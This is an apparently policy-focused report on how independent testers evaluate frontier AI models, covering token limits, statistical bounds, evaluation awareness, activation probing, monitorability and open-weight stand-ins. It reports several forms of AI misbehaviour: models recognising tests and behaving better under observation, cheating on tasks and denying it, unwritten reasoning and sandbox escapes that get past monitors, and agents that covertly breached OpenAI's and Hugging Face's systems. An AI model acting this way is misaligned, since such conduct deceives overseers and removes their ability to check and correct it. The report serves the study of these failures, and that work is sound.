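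Developers have a reasonable objection to longer tests. They often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a tester who starts a month early may examine something quite different from the final version. Testing in stages would help. Evaluators could build and debug their tests on early versions and save the last week for the final one.

Earlier testing also makes sense because some of the danger comes before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so a rule giving testers 20 business days before public release would not have prevented it.

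### How much computing a test can use

An agent can also run out of computing power before it finishes a task, because testers usually limit the number of tokens it can use to keep tests affordable and comparable. According to an earlier AISI study, until recently these limits made little difference, because most models got stuck quickly and wasted any extra tokens.

Newer models keep making progress as their token budgets grow. In July 2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its set of short hacking challenges only when they could use 10 million tokens or more, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens could break into one of its simulated networks, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

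The token limit can also change how dangerous a model appears. UK AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Estimated progress among models from the previous year was also about 60% faster at the higher limit. A government that relied on tests at the lower limit would underestimate both the current risk and how fast it was growing.

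UK AISI's comparison used 78 hacking tasks. Running each task once would take up to 195 million tokens in total at the lower limit and 3.9 billion at the higher one, and testers usually want several runs of each. The institute has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the savings where the result is still uncertain. This helps with cost, but not with a developer's limits on how fast the tester can use the model.

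More computing does not improve results on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. UK AISI found the largest gains in tasks such as programming and hacking, where an agent can check its own progress and try again.

A low limit could hide misalignment as well as ability. In UK AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked an outside developer only after its permitted attempts had failed. If the test had ended during those attempts, testers would have recorded only an honest failure.

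### What a clean result can prove

Even with plenty of time and computing, a tester who sees no bad behaviour can only put a limit on how common it is. Suppose the model fails in a fraction *p* of cases and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper bound, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

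(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

A model that passes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a popular model would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million requests, which it may answer in a short time.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
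| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

A tester would need 300 million trials without a failure to bring the last figure down to one. 30,000 failures would be unacceptable for a serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon, but would not matter for something harmless, such as an unnecessary apology.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs each of 100 scenarios 100 times has 10,000 trials. But if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, those trials show little more than 100 would, and the bound is closer to 3%.

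The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in real use, and more trials cannot make that true.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Models have become better at this and less likely to mention it. In UK AISI tests that O'Brien cites, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

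Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, always behaves well in those, and treats the rest as real. Of 10,000 clean trials, only 2,000 then say anything about its behaviour when it thinks nobody is checking. The bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, or 150,000 failures in 100 million uses. If a fraction *a* of the tests gives itself away, the general formula is:

*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *a*) × *n*)

As *a* approaches 1, the bound disappears. A model that recognised every test could pass any number of them and still misbehave every time in real use. Testers also rarely know what *a* is, because a model can recognise a test without showing it in its output. And the tests it doesn't recognise may be unusual in some other way, so even those 2,000 trials may not represent ordinary use.

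Experiments confirm that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove its remarks about being in a test. The share of runs in which o3 acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so a tester who saw only the original behaviour would have underestimated the problem by almost half. When they inserted such remarks into other runs, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

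*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), by an independent researcher, reports a similar effect in a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. On a task that invited cheating, the model took the improper shortcut 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when the researcher added a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The researcher spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative.

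Awareness of being tested does not always make models look better than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

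Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose improved its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. These findings also mean that a tester cannot simply assume every model is worse than it looks and lower its score to match.

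The comparison with real use needed records that only OpenAI had. A government tester could not repeat it without data on how customers use the model, and access to that data raises privacy problems that access to the weights does not.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks the test is a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of misalignment. Good behaviour deserves much less weight if the model suspects it is being tested.

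### What internal access adds

A tester who cannot trust a model's behaviour can look for evaluation awareness inside it. Anthropic's staff probed Mythos Preview's activations and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. With a different method, which translates activations into words, they found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had said nothing about it.

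Researchers can also use a technique called steering to try to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. They find a pattern in its activations that goes with believing "this is a test" and suppress it while the model works. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators now need these tools too. It would give them access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer uses steering in its own tests, Apollo thinks it should let outsiders do so through a controlled connection. In general, Apollo thinks evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that something else would work as well.

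Apollo specialises in detecting deception and would benefit from such a rule, but most of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic's published work. Parity is also easier to enforce than a fixed list, because a developer that describes an internal experiment in its system card cannot easily claim the experiment is impossible.

Steering a model by suppressing one pattern may disturb others, and the model might behave badly because the intervention disrupted its processing. A tester can check for this by suppressing random patterns of the same strength and comparing the results. A probe meant to detect a model's belief that it is being tested can also respond to a discussion of tests. Since these methods require judgement, a second group should be able to repeat them.

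Approved testers have better access than they had in 2024. UK AISI and METR have read raw chains of thought, and Transluce will review whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by cheating). With enough time and tokens, this access is probably adequate for finding most dangerous skills. It is weaker for finding misalignment, because Anthropic's own staff carried out the steering experiments that most directly addressed models' awareness of being tested.

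### Reasoning that no longer reaches the page

Chains of thought have been the most useful evidence of a model's motives, but they may be getting less informative. UK AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked this in unreleased models and found that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

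One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated escapes from weak sandboxes, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

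UK AISI told the models to do these things, so the results show what the models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, and its monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Later models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it out could undermine conclusions that testers have already published. METR's reassuring finding in its *Frontier Risk Report* depended partly on models having to write out long chains of reasoning. With such a later model, a tester who has the same access to the chain of thought will see less of what the model is planning, and will need access to its activations to know as much as METR did in the spring.

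## What academic and public examination finds that approved testers miss

Access to a model's activations helps only a tester who knows what to look for. State testers sometimes look beyond dangerous skills. When UK AISI studied cheating in its hacking tests, it also asked the five models about it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most would not admit it. But CAISI looks mainly at national security, and AISI describes its subjects as critical to national security and public safety. Academics and customers are not bound by a remit, and they have found several well-known faults in AI models by trying things that no testing programme had planned.

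### Bad code and a malicious model

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) credit Betley's group with discovering emergent misalignment. They reproduced it and found that training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also caused it. One model, trained on wrong answers about cars, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when they rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without giving it any examples to copy.

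OpenAI researchers then used access that outsiders lacked to find the cause of the misbehaviour. They trained a program to break GPT-4o's activations down into 2.1 million separate patterns, and picked out the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training. By strengthening these one at a time in an ordinary copy of the model, they found ten that strongly controlled its misbehaviour. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", sometimes showed that a model was misaligned before its answers did. Training on about 200 good examples was enough to repair a model that had been trained on insecure code.

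Approved testers would probably not have found this first. They usually fine-tune a model to bring out a dangerous skill, which they then measure. They would have had little reason to train a model on bad code and ask what it would do as ruler of the world. An enclave user would have had to persuade the developer to approve a training run with no obvious purpose. Betley's group could try the idea because OpenAI sold fine-tuning to ordinary customers.

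### Checking the scoreboard

Outsiders also examine the tests themselves. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2024, the AI company Cohere noticed that its model was appearing in fewer matchups than its rivals' models. When it asked why, it learned that some developers were testing several versions privately.

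*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Cohere and several universities, analysed 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold scores they disliked. It also found that 205 models had been quietly removed from the contests, though the official list of retired models had only 47.

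Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the models are equally good. If 27 identical models each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of this effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena added that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that it had run nine such tests for Cohere in 2025.

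Cohere had an obvious interest in the outcome, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, and that interest was also why anyone investigated. Users contributed too, by noticing that the Llama 4 they could download lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version, as Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported.

Arena changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, and it publishes a list of retired models. But developers can still test many versions privately and see the results before anyone else does.

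State testers examine models, so they would not normally look at a leaderboard's rules. An enclave would not have helped either, because it could certify that each of the 27 tests was honest without revealing how many there had been. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts any organisation that hides part of its testing process as a private evaluator, including Chatbot Arena, despite its public voting. By that definition, most state testing is also private.

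Approved testers can still be good critics of other people's methods. UK AISI has criticised research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that some researchers defended the rigour of their work and others blamed readers for misinterpreting it. This useful argument could take place because the studies were public.

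### Faults that show up in ordinary use

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, support their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model had praised delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

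According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's automated test results looked good before release, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users could report the sycophancy, but only OpenAI could trace it to these changes.

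OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let bad behaviour block a release even when the evidence was hard to quantify, and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. Users and OpenAI's own monitoring had both helped to catch the problem.

A government tester could have found this fault with ordinary questions, and researchers using a secure enclave could have compared the old and new versions. But OpenAI saw the change as a fairly subtle update, one of several to a model it had released a year earlier. A developer is unlikely to send every such update to a government institute, and the institute would probably have checked this one for dangerous capabilities first.

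Another case involved a fault outside the model. In early 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 of its session records, covering 234,760 actions. According to InfoQ (2026), she found that the tool had begun editing code before examining it properly and that its reasoning had become shallower.

Anthropic investigated and found three separate problems with Claude Code. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) notes that the models did not cause them. One bug affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but kept deleting it at every step, so Claude Code seemed forgetful.

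Anthropic had missed the problems partly because its staff used different versions of the software and partly because its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. It promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to release changes more gradually. Anthropic did not confirm all of Laurenzo's audit, and some of it may have been wrong. But a tester who examined only the model's weights, in an enclave or elsewhere, would have found nothing wrong.

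Ordinary use also reveals what people choose to do with a model. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted over eight days. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women, and that 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18.

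The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. DW reported that xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers and blocked requests for sexualised images where they were illegal. By mid-January the share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen below 10% on X, but AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website would still produce more explicit ones.

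UK AISI studies criminal misuse, and its tests could have shown that Grok would make these images, but not how many people would ask for them or that users would post them as replies to the women pictured. AI Forensics could count the images because they were public. If people had made them in a private app, researchers would have needed xAI's records to count them.

### ChatGPT Health and its critics

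In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers medical questions. Doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested it without being commissioned by OpenAI and published their results in *Nature Medicine* in February. They believe theirs was the first independent evaluation of the service, which OpenAI says "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

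Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They varied each one in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department.

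In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the chatbot told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is the source of the widely reported figure of 52%. But those 64 responses covered only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

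Its crisis warnings were also erratic. A banner with a suicide helpline appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared every time the description contained only symptoms, but never when the description also included normal laboratory results.

A team in Australia suspected that making a chatbot answer with a single letter had distorted the results, and tested this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). On the team's own asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency department in at most a quarter of trials when they had to pick a letter, but every time when they could answer freely.

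Repeating the experiment with Mount Sinai's own cases and six models cast doubt on that explanation. Free-text answers now scored slightly worse overall than answers in the original format, at 79% compared with 82%. In the emergency cases, the models recommended care that was not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time in free text. All the free-text errors were recommendations to get care the same day, which did not fit well anywhere on the scoring scale.

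Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore revised their own earlier criticism. They concluded that the 52% figure does not hold across models and depends heavily on how researchers ask and score the questions. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, so the figure may still be right for that product. Their argument concerns urgency ratings and does not address the findings about crisis warnings.

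Patients' health is largely outside CAISI's remit. An enclave user could easily have run all 960 prompts if the enclave held the whole product, including the software that displays the banner. But if the questions had stayed secret, as enclaves allow, the Australian team could not have rerun them, and readers would have seen the 52% figure without knowing how fragile it was.

### Thirty weak groups and two strong teams

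Most outside groups have less skill, money and access than UK AISI or METR, but there can be far more of them. Suppose each group has a probability *p* of finding a certain flaw, and *n* groups search independently. As with the spot checks on a provider's answers, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Two strong teams that each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw will together find it 75% of the time, while thirty weak groups with a 10% chance each will find it 96% of the time. The weak groups' advantage is even larger if a discovery counts only when a second group makes it independently.

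| | Two strong teams, 50% each | Thirty weak groups, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finds the flaw | 75% | 96% |
| At least two find it | 25% | 82% |
| At least one raises a false alarm about a sound model, at 5% each | 10% | 79% |

The last row shows a drawback of having many testers. Thirty groups will often produce at least one wrong report, and a newspaper may print it before anyone checks it. Open scrutiny therefore relies on other people being able to repeat a test, as the Australian team did.

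The calculation also assumes that the groups search independently, and they usually don't. Suppose half of all flaws leave no trace in a model's answers, so a group with an ordinary account can never find them. Each weak group finds the other half with a probability of 20%, which keeps its average at 10%. Together the thirty groups now find:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^30) ≈ 50%

Adding another thousand weak groups would not raise the share of flaws found above 50%. Strong teams can have the same problem. If two of them use the same methods and find exactly the same half of the flaws, the second adds nothing. If the flaws the strong teams miss are independent of those the weak groups miss, all of them together would find 75%.

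Approved testers may share blind spots because UK AISI and CAISI do some of their research together and developers keep choosing from the same few evaluators. Academics differ more in their interests, but they also depend on industry. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector, and that those who stay in universities often need corporate partnerships to get enough computing power. A professor who relies on a developer for computing power may be reluctant to embarrass it.

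### Terms of service and safe harbours

Outsiders also risk losing their access. A researcher who tries to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, and developers' terms of service often forbid both. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. It notes that the rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to break the models' safeguards even to assess threats to US national security.

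Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The Stanford team reviewed seven developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some paid people for finding security holes, but few encouraged research on other kinds of harm.

The team proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who act in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for one in March 2024. Software security researchers already have similar protections. Many companies promise not to pursue them, the field has established practices for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice has its own safeguards for such work.

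Developers might worry that attackers would pose as researchers. A safe harbour could address this by setting conditions on conduct, such as reporting a flaw privately first and leaving other users' data alone. Checking everyone's credentials in advance would be safer for the developer, but it would replace open scrutiny with more vetting and exclude amateurs such as the first users to complain about GPT-4o.

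A safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, but even a generous one would not give them the activations, raw chains of thought or older model versions needed for deeper research. It also would not help most researchers in a lockdown, because they would have no accounts.

Openness also helps attackers, because they can read research papers. Papers on emergent misalignment describe which kinds of training data turn a model malicious and which internal patterns to strengthen, and anyone with a downloadable model could use those methods. The same papers describe how to detect and reverse the damage, so developers probably gained more from them than attackers did.

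### Holz's argument

Holz argued in *Science* in August 2026 that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify, because the results of tests on unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies. He gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing their models' break-ins, but thought outsiders could not have discovered them, let alone reproduced or verified them.

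The Hugging Face break-in partly contradicts his claim about discovery. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected an intrusion carried out from start to finish by an autonomous AI system. According to the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which reconstructs events from an OpenAI talk, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected it.

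Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again after finding some of Hugging Face's credentials during an internal investigation. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruders had used them. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) gives the same account of how OpenAI found out.

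Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, but only because it was the victim. In the preceding weeks, the agents had been communicating secretly and attacking OpenAI's own systems, where no outsider could have seen them. Hugging Face also did not know whose agents they were or what they were trying to do, and nobody outside OpenAI could run the unreleased prototype to see whether it would do the same thing again. Holz is therefore right about reproduction and verification, and also about discovery when the activity stays inside the developer's systems.

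### Open-weight models as stand-ins

A supporter of lockdown could answer that academics don't need the restricted models, because they can study open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. These have advantages for research, since nobody has to approve an experiment, anyone can use white-box methods, and a developer cannot withdraw a version partway through a study.

Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on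 cyber* (2026).

The open-weight stand-ins are most out of date on hacking, which is a main reason for restricting models and so where researchers would need them most. Raschka's three-month gap also understates how far they trail a locked model, since he compared open-weight models with closed ones at their public release. A lockdown might widen the gap further, because if open-weight developers improve their models partly by training on the answers of closed ones, they would have less to train on.

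Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, made by the same company, came out less than three months apart but reacted very differently to being told that they were in a benchmark. Someone who had studied only the older model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the newer one.

Emergent misalignment transfers much better. Betley's group described it in GPT-4o, and other researchers have since produced it in many open-weight models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that several groups independently arrived at similar explanations. One group found that models trained separately to misbehave had developed almost the same internal pattern.

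*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studied four open-weight models, so academics could do the work without access to a closed one. It used OpenAI's approach of comparing a model before and after training. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model made it give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on these human-written pages did not reliably make a model malicious, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did, even across different models.

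| What researchers learn from one model | Does it hold for others? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How a kind of training changes behaviour | Often | Emergent misalignment appears in GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open-weight models |
| A method of investigation | Often, with new settings | Researchers used OpenAI's before-and-after comparison on four open-weight models |
| How often a model fails | Rarely | On one asthma case in a forced-letter format, one model was right 25 times out of 25 and another never |
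| A tendency to do harm | Not reliably | In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1% |
| A fault in the surrounding software | Almost never | Claude Code's memory bug affected one product |

Open-weight models are therefore useful for discovering mechanisms and developing tests, but judging whether a particular closed model is safe requires running the tests on that model. With emergent misalignment, OpenAI's researchers studied an outside discovery with their internal tools and published what they found. During a lockdown, academics could still make such discoveries and pass on their tests, but they would learn whether the restricted model had the same fault only if the developer or an approved tester tested for it and was free to tell them.
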